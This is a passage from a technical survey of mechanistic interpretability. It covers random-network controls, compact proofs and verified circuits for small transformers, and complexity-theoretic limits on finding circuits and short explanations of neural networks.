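A map with this effect exists for Pythia-1b. That result is hard to believe, but there is a more plausible example in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so if the model has a variable for carrying the one, swapping its value from the second sum into the first should give 81. Searches using rotations had not found such a variable. A search using slightly more flexible linear maps found one, but the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten.

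Removing both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model could be compensating, but the simplest conclusion is that the model doesn't use this variable to add.

Another response is to require an explanation to hold on new inputs. This test works well against maps that memorize. In the indirect-object experiments, a non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. The test doesn't expose parasite features, which passed on sentences and sums held back from training. Removing the directions is a better check for these features.

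### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the many locations it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) takes its title from this study. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method finds in it is a false positive.

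Sparse autoencoders produce many such findings. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of the same models. A language model described what each feature responds to, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activate that feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random models were similar. But when every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding, the scores fell to about chance.

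That control suggests an explanation. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to a single word, and those are easy to describe. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model, though it may have.

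Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead. They kept the language model intact but froze the autoencoder's encoder or decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Even slight movement leaves room for learning, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. The versions with a fully frozen encoder or decoder therefore give a cleaner comparison.

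They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. These three found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons* is a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to many randomized ones, and calculate

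p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomized networks)

If three of 100 randomized networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomized networks are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if the trained network does better than all of them.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but at no layer was it significantly better than probes trained on randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. The comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain the information, much of which is already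 present in the words' embeddings and survives random layers.

The choice of randomized network therefore matters. To test whether Pythia-160m's layers compute the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude moderately well, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomized ones.

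Random controls are a good defence against false discoveries. They would have exposed the non-linear maps, because if every random network also scores 100%, the p-value is 1. They would probably not expose the carrying variable in Llama, since a random network can't add and is unlikely to have a direction that shifts the answer by ten. Researchers also can't use them to choose among the 45,543 readings of the XOR network. *The Dead Salmons* calls this kind of correction a low bar, and also asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, how uncertain it is, and which alternatives remain.

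### Choosing between accounts, or keeping several

More varied interventions can sometimes decide between explanations. Méloux and colleagues show this on a tiny network in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A, only B or both is perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference can break it because the two are interchangeable.

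If A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both is left. Adding interventions can never increase the number of accounts that fit perfectly. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because backup routes may operate only on some inputs. The search that found GPT-2 small's backup name movers was for one narrow task.

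Predictions can also help researchers choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data used to build it from its *fruitfulness*, its success on data that weren't available then. The bracket circuit that correctly predicted errors on long lists was fruitful in this sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value simplicity, but note that it can mean the number of parts an explanation needs, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these may favour different explanations. Predictions can't distinguish explanations that give the same output for every input, so choosing between those still requires interventions.

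Researchers may not need to choose between some competing explanations. Sun and Toneva, whose method compares networks without requiring a description of their algorithms, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested the method on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers implemented six hand-written algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high for similarity, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

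Grouping accounts in this way could remove many of the apparent conflicts in the XOR experiments, where some accounts differ only in detail. It can't reconcile an account based on sorting with one based on counting. It also depends on knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva took that information from circuits that other researchers had found, so any doubt about those circuits also applies to their results.

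Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the account is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can use any account that does so reliably, but changing the network requires more care. An engineer who trusted the circuit with only A would delete A and find the network's behavior unchanged.

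## Proving that an account matches the network

Random controls and extra interventions can expose a wrong account, but they test only some of the possible cases, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned an account of a mechanism into a proof about performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

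The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. Each input is a list of four numbers with 64 possible values each, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 cases. The result is exact, but each extra number multiplies the cases by 64. For lists of twenty numbers, this proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

### From a mechanism to a proof

The transformers find the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the list (18, 18, 21, 18), the 21 gets about 93% of the attention. In (20, 20, 21, 20), it gets only about 53%, so lists with near ties are harder.

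A proof based on this account has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The second is the calculation, run on one network's weights, and the length of the proof is the number of operations this takes. The account guides the choice of calculation, but the proof doesn't assume the account is true, so a wrong account leads to a low bound on accuracy rather than a false one.

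These proofs must assume the worst case for any detail the calculation skips. In effect, they replace the unexplained parts of a network with the most damaging values possible, whereas ordinary ablation uses zeros or averages.

The attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. The network must therefore be right on the list (17, 5, 40, 12) if it is right on every list that has 40 as its largest number, 12 as its last and at most one other number from the original list, such as (17, 17, 40, 12) or (5, 5, 40, 12). This means the proof has to consider only three numbers at a time, however long the list is. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

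Still shorter proofs use only two numbers at a time. They add up the separate worst cases for each part of the network, even if those worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving one part's average effect into the other before taking the minimums, which recovers the full 10 in this example.

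| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with averages moved | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without this step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks are right 99.92% of the time, so nearly all of the shortfall from 100% comes from the proofs rather than the networks' mistakes.

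A more accurate account of a network can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, and the better bound comes from knowing which parts of the network vary with which numbers. Some of the short proofs treat the attention scores as one simple pattern, and their bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern.

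For lists of twenty numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% and took less than two minutes.

### Why small errors spoil the bound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. To reduce the computation, Gross and colleagues extracted the strongest patterns from each matrix, calculated their effect exactly, and bounded the effect of the remainder. In the network they examined most closely, the remainder could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. This is harmless because, on the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next.

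Finding the figure of 1.85, however, requires multiplying the leftover matrices together, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid. The alternatives give looser limits:

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 7.94 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch any input | 43 |
| Bound each matrix in turn, without multiplying any | 97 |
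| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

An error of 2,732 would be about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63. Even the limit of 97 weakens a proof a lot, and proofs that bounded the matrices one at a time guaranteed an accuracy of only about 30%.

The limits are so loose because each leftover matrix stretches some directions much more than others. The errors would reach their maximum only if each matrix and the next stretched the same direction most. These directions don't line up in the trained network, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so the proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. A deeper network has more steps at which the worst case can grow. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of how errors typically combine.

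### Later proofs

The original networks had no MLPs and performed an easy task. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later researchers obtained useful bounds for a transformer trained on modular addition and for networks trained on other group operations (rules for combining two elements, such as following one rearrangement of objects with another). More detailed accounts again gave better bounds.

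These proofs have also helped to choose between rival accounts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converts both a new account of these networks and earlier ones into proofs. The new account gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds, which is better evidence for it than a claim that it seems to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the tightness of the bound as a measure of an account's accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of its simplicity. An account that improves on both is clearly better, but a gain in one alone may come at the expense of the other.

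Proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because people have had to write each one by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes building them from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but shares its features across layers.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a program called a solver to check whether a small circuit makes the same decision as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared set, and whether each connection in the circuit is necessary. If the circuit is too hard to translate into a form the solver can check, the solver checks a symbolic explanation of the circuit instead, so the guarantee applies to the explanation and not directly to the circuit.

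### Circuits that agree throughout a region

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and it may fail on inputs that are only slightly different. For example, suppose a circuit for the two-neuron XOR network keeps h1 and sets h2 to 0. On the input (1, 0), the circuit and the network both give 1. But if each value can vary by up to 0.05, the input could be (1.05, 0.05), where the network gives 0.9 and the circuit gives 1.1. The circuit matches the network throughout this region to within 0.2, but not to within 0.1.

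In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automatically check whether a circuit matches an image network across a region of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to determine whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than an allowed amount. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, as long as the program can confirm that what remains still agrees with the original.

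Each circuit covers just three images and the inputs close to them. The table compares these circuits with those from an ordinary search, which tests only the three images themselves.

| Network's task | Parts | Ordinary circuit: size, time | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Verified circuit: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6, 0.3 s | 19.2% | 15.8, 612 s |
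| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9, 0.1 s | 27.6% | 29.6, 991 s |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5, 0.2 s | 46.5% | 19.2, 2,971 s |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8, 180 s |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger and always hold within the verified regions, but those regions are small. For the digits, each input value could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average circuit contained 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so it was hardly simpler.

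In the three classification tasks, "agreement" also means only that the circuit's score for the correct class stays within a set distance of the network's, which was 2 for the digits. The circuit could still give another class a higher score. Hadad and colleagues repeated the tests with other criteria, including one that preserves the correct class's lead over the runner-up.

A second guarantee requires the circuit to agree with the network when the parts outside the circuit are set to any values they could take on inputs in the region, not just to zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found using zeros or averages met this standard. Finding a circuit that was certain to meet it took from about three minutes to an hour and a half.

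Combining the two guarantees can also help the search for a circuit. If two parts of a network cancel each other, a search that removes one part at a time keeps both, although it could safely drop the pair. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit that meets both guarantees never breaks either guarantee. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can safely be removed, though a smaller circuit made of different parts may still exist.

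All this depends on verification programs, which can't yet handle the largest models. Exact verification is also computationally hard in the worst case.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee about the search itself, which is that changing a few of the example inputs won't change the circuit. Their method works with any search:

1. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
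2. Search for a circuit using the examples that are left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part appears.
4. Keep a part if it appears in more than a chosen share of the circuits, such as 95%. Rule it out if it is missing from more than 95%, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The final circuit contains only the parts that step 4 keeps. These parts are stable because replacing one example can change at most 40% of the circuits. The other 60% come from runs that delete that example. A part that appeared in 95% of the circuits will therefore still appear in at least 55%. If two examples change, only 36% of the runs delete both, and the part could fall to 31%.

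In general, if p is the probability of deletion and t is the threshold, the certificate covers r additions, deletions or replacements as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − t

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, r is 1, and it rises to 50 with p = 0.99 and t = 0.9. The counts come from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that a part's certified status stays the same, but they prove only that the part keeps its majority. A part that fell from 95% to 55% would keep its majority but no longer pass the threshold, so repeating the procedure on the changed examples could leave it undecided.

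This method works on much larger networks than verification does, including ResNet-101 (an image model) and GPT-2 small. With 50 images per class, the image circuits were certified against one change. The GPT-2 circuits were certified against 8 to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, although at the highest deletion rate each search used only about one prompt on average. The method takes little computing time because the program can store and reuse each image's scores. For ResNet-101, a certified circuit took 2.4 seconds and an ordinary one took 1.0.

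The certified circuits were usually smaller. On the indirect-object task, they needed 12.9% of GPT-2 small's connections to answer every ordinary test prompt correctly, compared with 30% for the uncertified circuits.

On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have had a perfect score. The circuits must also have disagreed with the network on at least 87% of these photographs, on average, so they don't describe what the network does with such images.

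A stable circuit can still be incorrect. A search that didn't use its examples and returned the same circuit every time would pass this test.

### Guarantees without understanding

Running the largest-number transformers on every input gives the tightest bound but reveals nothing about how they work. Shorter proofs, however, generally need more understanding. Gross and colleagues estimate how many unexplained numbers from the network each proof relies on: about a billion for the exhaustive proof and about 8,000 for the sub-cubic one.

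But a short proof requires only the understanding that helps shorten it. For one of the proofs, it is enough to know that the attention scores nearly follow a single pattern. A person would also want to know that the pattern rises steadily with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't require this, so a program searching for short proofs couldn't be expected to find it. They also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

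*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verified circuits certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit. Hadad and colleagues' toy example shows how this can happen. Their network combines six parts with XOR, and its output always equals its second input, x2. One part copies x2. Two others compute x1 and x1 XOR x2, whose XOR is also x2. The single part and the pair are both perfect circuits, and neither contains anything superfluous. A proof that either one matches the network on every input would be correct.

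## What mathematics rules out

Hadad and colleagues' searches for verified circuits were slow, and better software may speed them up. But some questions about programs and networks provably have no general solution method, and many others almost certainly have no efficient one. The implications for a trained network depend on the assumptions behind each proof.

### Questions that no procedure can settle

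In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial question about what programs do is *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem covers questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever outputs 7, but not questions about how its code is written.

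The theorem holds because programs can run forever. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program ever outputs 7. We could then use it to determine whether any program P ever stops, by applying it to a new program that runs P, discards P's output, and outputs 7 if P finishes. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

A network, by contrast, performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops. If it also has finitely many possible inputs, a computer can in principle settle any question about its behaviour by trying them all, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. A computer that tested 10^18 of the ten-by-ten grey pictures every second would need more than 10^222 seconds to test them all.

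Language models are a less obvious case because they take their own output as input, so the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of problems, but this doesn't cover a model that takes its own output as input. With unlimited memory, such a model could behave like an ordinary program, and Rice's theorem could apply. But real models have a maximum text length and store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so they still have finitely many states.

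Some problems become undecidable again in theoretical models without those limits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. For idealized transformers that can read texts of any length, the problem is undecidable, even if the precision of their numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text. Fixing a maximum length, or the number of bits per number, makes the problem decidable but still very hard in the worst case.

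Fixed precision also doesn't guarantee a short description. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers whose attention heads each attend to exactly one position. Every such transformer with fixed precision has an exactly equivalent automaton. Some of these transformers can count up to 2^(2^N), although their size grows only as a fixed power of N. When N is 6, that count is about 18 billion billion. Their smallest equivalent automata also grow doubly exponentially, so even a perfect run of L* would produce an automaton too large for a person to read.

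The size of the description depends on the notation. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that an equivalent formula in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements such as "every *b* comes right after an *a*", need be at most exponentially larger than the transformer. That is far smaller than the automaton can be, but still too large to read in the worst case. Checking whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also intractable. Under standard assumptions, no method can always do it in less than doubly exponential time.

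### Hard questions about a single decision

Most questions about real networks are decidable, so the main concern is how long they take to answer. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

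Networks inherit this difficulty because they can imitate logic. For inputs of 0 or 1,

NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

and any logical formula can be built from these two operations. Asking whether some input makes the resulting network output 1 is therefore the same as asking whether the formula can be true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. With 100 inputs, there are about 10^30 combinations to try.

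*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, single neurons with a yes-or-no output, and multilayer ReLU networks on four questions about why a model gives a particular answer. "Easy" in the table means solvable in polynomial time.

| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
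| Do these inputs guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for "no" answers, which a computer can quickly check when given a proof such as a counterexample. Solving a problem in Σ₂ᵖ combines the difficulties of both classes, because it requires finding a suitable set of inputs and then showing that the set has no counterexample. #P contains problems of counting solutions, and theorists believe the hardest of these are harder still.

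It is easy to find the smallest input change that flips a single neuron's output, because each input affects the total separately. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when 5·x1 + 3·x2 + x3 is at least 4. For the input (1, 1, 0), the total is 8. Switching off x1 lowers the total the most, to 3, which flips the output. Changing the most influential inputs first always finds the smallest change. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so inputs can't be ranked this way. In the XOR network, for example, changing either input flips the output, but changing both leaves it the same.

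The results support the common view that trees and single neurons are easier to interpret than networks, but they don't rank trees against single neurons. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees an answer is NP-complete even for a tree. Exact counting is hard for a single neuron, but an efficient algorithm can approximate the count. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for networks.

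These problems are already hard for networks with a few layers, but depth still matters by a finer measure. Barceló and colleagues show that, if another standard assumption holds, finding the smallest change is easier for certain networks with 6 layers than for similar ones with 36. They also warn that these results concern the worst case and that complexity is only a stand-in for what people find interpretable.

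### Hard questions about circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) similarly analyzed circuits in multilayer networks, where a circuit is a set of neurons that gives the network's output when everything else is removed. The table separates questions about specified inputs from questions about every possible input.

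| Question | Specified inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Do some k neurons form a working circuit? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include at least one from every working circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Is the output unchanged whenever up to k of these neurons are removed? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
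| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | easy | open |
| Which circuit works but fails without one identified neuron? | easy | open |

Accepting a nearly optimal answer doesn't help much with the first four questions. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set of neurons that exceeds the smallest possible size by at most a fixed number, or by an arbitrarily small percentage. Allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally doesn't help either. Counting how many working circuits a network has is also intractable, so nobody can easily find out whether a search is likely to find a good one.

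Limiting the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, and the size of its weights doesn't make the circuit search tractable, but narrowing the question sometimes does. For example, testing whether removing any combination of 20 chosen neurons changes the output takes at most 2^20 (about a million) runs per input, however large the rest of the network is.

The last row of the table describes a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is easy to find. A program can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that last removal works, and it stops working without the neuron removed. But the other neurons in it may all be superfluous, and if the first removal changes the output, the circuit is the whole network.

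ACDC also removes parts one at a time and runs in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of finding a minimal circuit but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which would explain why its circuits can be useful and still contain unnecessary parts. They also suggest that the gap between the table's two columns partly explains why circuits can pass tests on one dataset and fail elsewhere. This explanation is less convincing for the failures described earlier, because a search run only on addition prompts provides no information about other tasks, however long it runs.

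A program can efficiently translate the NP-complete questions into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. Solvers often handle such formulas well in practice, despite the bad worst case. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete question, about circuits that work on every input, is believed to have no such efficient translation.

### Restrictions that make answers cheaper

Some models are easier to analyse because their parts don't interact. An *additive model* applies a separate function to each input and adds up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that when each input has only a few possible values, an algorithm can efficiently find the smallest change that alters an answer, or the smallest set of inputs that guarantees that answer. This is true even if every function is a neural network.

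For ten inputs with five values each, there are 9,765,625 combinations of inputs, but 50 evaluations are enough to find the highest and lowest value of each input's function. To check whether certain inputs guarantee an answer, the algorithm fixes those inputs and gives each of the others the value that counts most against that answer. These worst cases can all occur together, unlike those in some of the compact proofs about transformers that find the largest number.

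The same questions become hard again if the inputs vary continuously and the functions are neural networks. Even when each input takes only a few values, it is hard to determine whether a given input *ever* affects the model's yes-or-no answer. A small contribution matters only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total close enough to the threshold, and there may be too many combinations to check.

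*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies this kind of question for any system that makes decisions. It is easy to see from the code that an input is unnecessary if the program never reads it. Proving that an input the program does read is unnecessary means ruling out every pair of cases that differ only in that input and require different decisions, whereas finding one such pair proves that the input is necessary. When a compact circuit defines the system's scores, deciding whether an input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, even for one yes-or-no input and two possible decisions.

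There can also be more than one choice of which inputs to remove. If two hazard sensors always agree, for example, either can be removed, but not both. When circuits define which combinations of inputs can occur, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to determine whether some set of at most k inputs preserves every decision.

Simas uses a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits to show how much the inputs and the form of the model matter. The tree reads each image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the tree's answers on 510 distinct test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Someone who relied on the test images would have removed four blocks that can change the answer.

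The larger check was feasible because the tree has only 121 leaves, each covering a box of inputs with the same answer. If two leaves with different answers allow the same values for every remaining block, the removal is unsafe. The check compares at most 7,260 pairs of leaves instead of testing billions of inputs. Many of those inputs don't look like handwriting, so the stricter result may matter only to someone who expects unusual or hostile inputs. For a model that doesn't come with a useful structure like the tree's boxes, someone would first have to find one.

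### Functions with no short description

Even unlimited computing time can't produce a short description if none exists. A program of k bits or fewer can be any of

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1

strings, and each string describes at most one function. There are therefore at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions with descriptions that short.

A yes-or-no function of ten binary inputs gives an answer for each of 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Fewer than 2^101 of them, or less than one in 2^923, can have a description of 100 bits or less. Even if the description can be 1,000 bits long, almost the length of the full table of answers, only about one function in eight million can have one.

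Allowing errors makes little difference if the description is very short. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the same counting argument to bound how well short descriptions can approximate a random function. For ten inputs, fewer than one function in 10^25 has a 100-bit description that is right on at least three-quarters of the input combinations.

Rao claims that this holds for descriptions almost as long as the table, but the proof works only up to about 18% of the table's length, and the wider claim is false. A description could list the right answers for 60% of the combinations and give a single answer for all the rest, whichever is more common among them. It would be wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, so its error would be at most 20%.

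Functions that change smoothly are easier to approximate, but the difficulty can still grow quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most 1 for every unit of distance, and an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable. We can divide the input space into boxes and record one output for each. This takes 5 boxes for one input, 64 for two and about 1.1 trillion for ten. If the data fill only a small part of the space, far fewer boxes may be enough.

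That calculation gives a length that is always sufficient but not always necessary. Rao also states a minimum error for short descriptions of *every* such smooth function. This can't be right, because a function that always outputs 0.5 meets the condition and has an exact one-line description.

### The complexity gap

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's *complexity-gap theorem* states that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would compute the model's function and be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible.

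The theorem therefore limits functionally equivalent descriptions. It doesn't concern the number of weights, which may be far greater than the shortest program needs. The modular-addition network has many thousands of weights, but if it answers every pair correctly, the expression (a + b) mod 113 gives all its answers. The 16-million-line program for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, although they didn't have to match the network on every input.

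The theorem also does not limit an account of the mechanism in the same way. The two- and three-neuron XOR networks compute the same function, which has a single Kolmogorov complexity. An account of their mechanisms has to distinguish the networks, so it may need more detail than the shortest program for the function.

No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every function. A short program proves that a function is simple, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex. Even a short program may not help a person understand the function. For example, a few lines of code can generate a huge network's apparently random weights from one starting number, but reading those lines reveals almost nothing about how the network behaves.

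### Does this make regulation impossible?

Rao concludes from the theorem that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Rao argues that people can understand explanations only up to some level of complexity, models can exceed any such level, and the error must stop being negligible as the gap grows.

The last step doesn't follow, because the theorem Rao cites for it gives only a fixed bound on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. For a yes-or-no classifier, the worst-case error is 1 if the explanation is wrong about even one input. It stays 1 however large the gap in complexity is, and it doesn't measure how often the explanation is wrong.

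A simple rule can have a tiny average error even when the classifier it describes is far more complex. For example, a classifier of ten-by-ten grey pictures could follow a one-line rule except on a billion specified pictures, where its answers are arbitrary. Its complexity will almost certainly be around a billion bits, yet the one-line rule is wrong on at most a billion of more than 10^240 pictures. The error may be serious if people use the exceptional pictures, but that depends on the inputs and not on the gap in complexity.

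The claim also wrongly implies that capability requires complexity. A program that plays chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation would be short, though no computer could finish running it.

A weaker version of the claim is true. If no explanation of a particular model is both short and accurate enough to satisfy a rule, no one can comply with that rule. This follows from the definitions, and a regulator would still need evidence that a real model has no such explanation. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction, because it requires users to be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. But interpreting an output doesn't necessarily require a short program that reproduces the whole system. Rao also proves that explanations of the model's behaviour near particular inputs have, on average, no more error than the best explanation of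 the whole model, and can have much less.

### Rules and memorized facts

The counting argument applies to parts of real networks, because some of what they learn is closer to a list than to a rule. The roughly 3,830 pairs that the modular-addition network memorized all follow one rule, so a single line stating that rule could replace the list. If the researchers had assigned each pair a random answer from 0 to 112, almost certainly no such short rule would exist. Each answer would take about 6.8 bits to record, so no exact description of the memorized answers could be much shorter than 26,000 bits.

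A language model that has memorized a million unrelated ten-digit numbers presents the same problem on a larger scale. An exact description of the model would need about 33 million bits for the numbers alone, and better methods or notation can't reduce that. Most facts are less arbitrary, since dates, names and places follow patterns, but patterns rarely determine a fact completely.

This limits how short a complete account can be, but people can still understand the part of the model that uses the facts. A short, general explanation could describe how the model finds a country's capital and leave the capitals in a table, much as a programmer can understand a database without knowing its contents. To predict the model's answer for a particular country, someone would still need the table, including any entries the model got wrong.

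Rules and lists are hard to separate in practice, as Goodfire's feature for a single starting year showed. A few such exceptions lengthen a description only slightly, but millions would make it unreadable even if each were easy to understand.

### Are trained networks worst cases?

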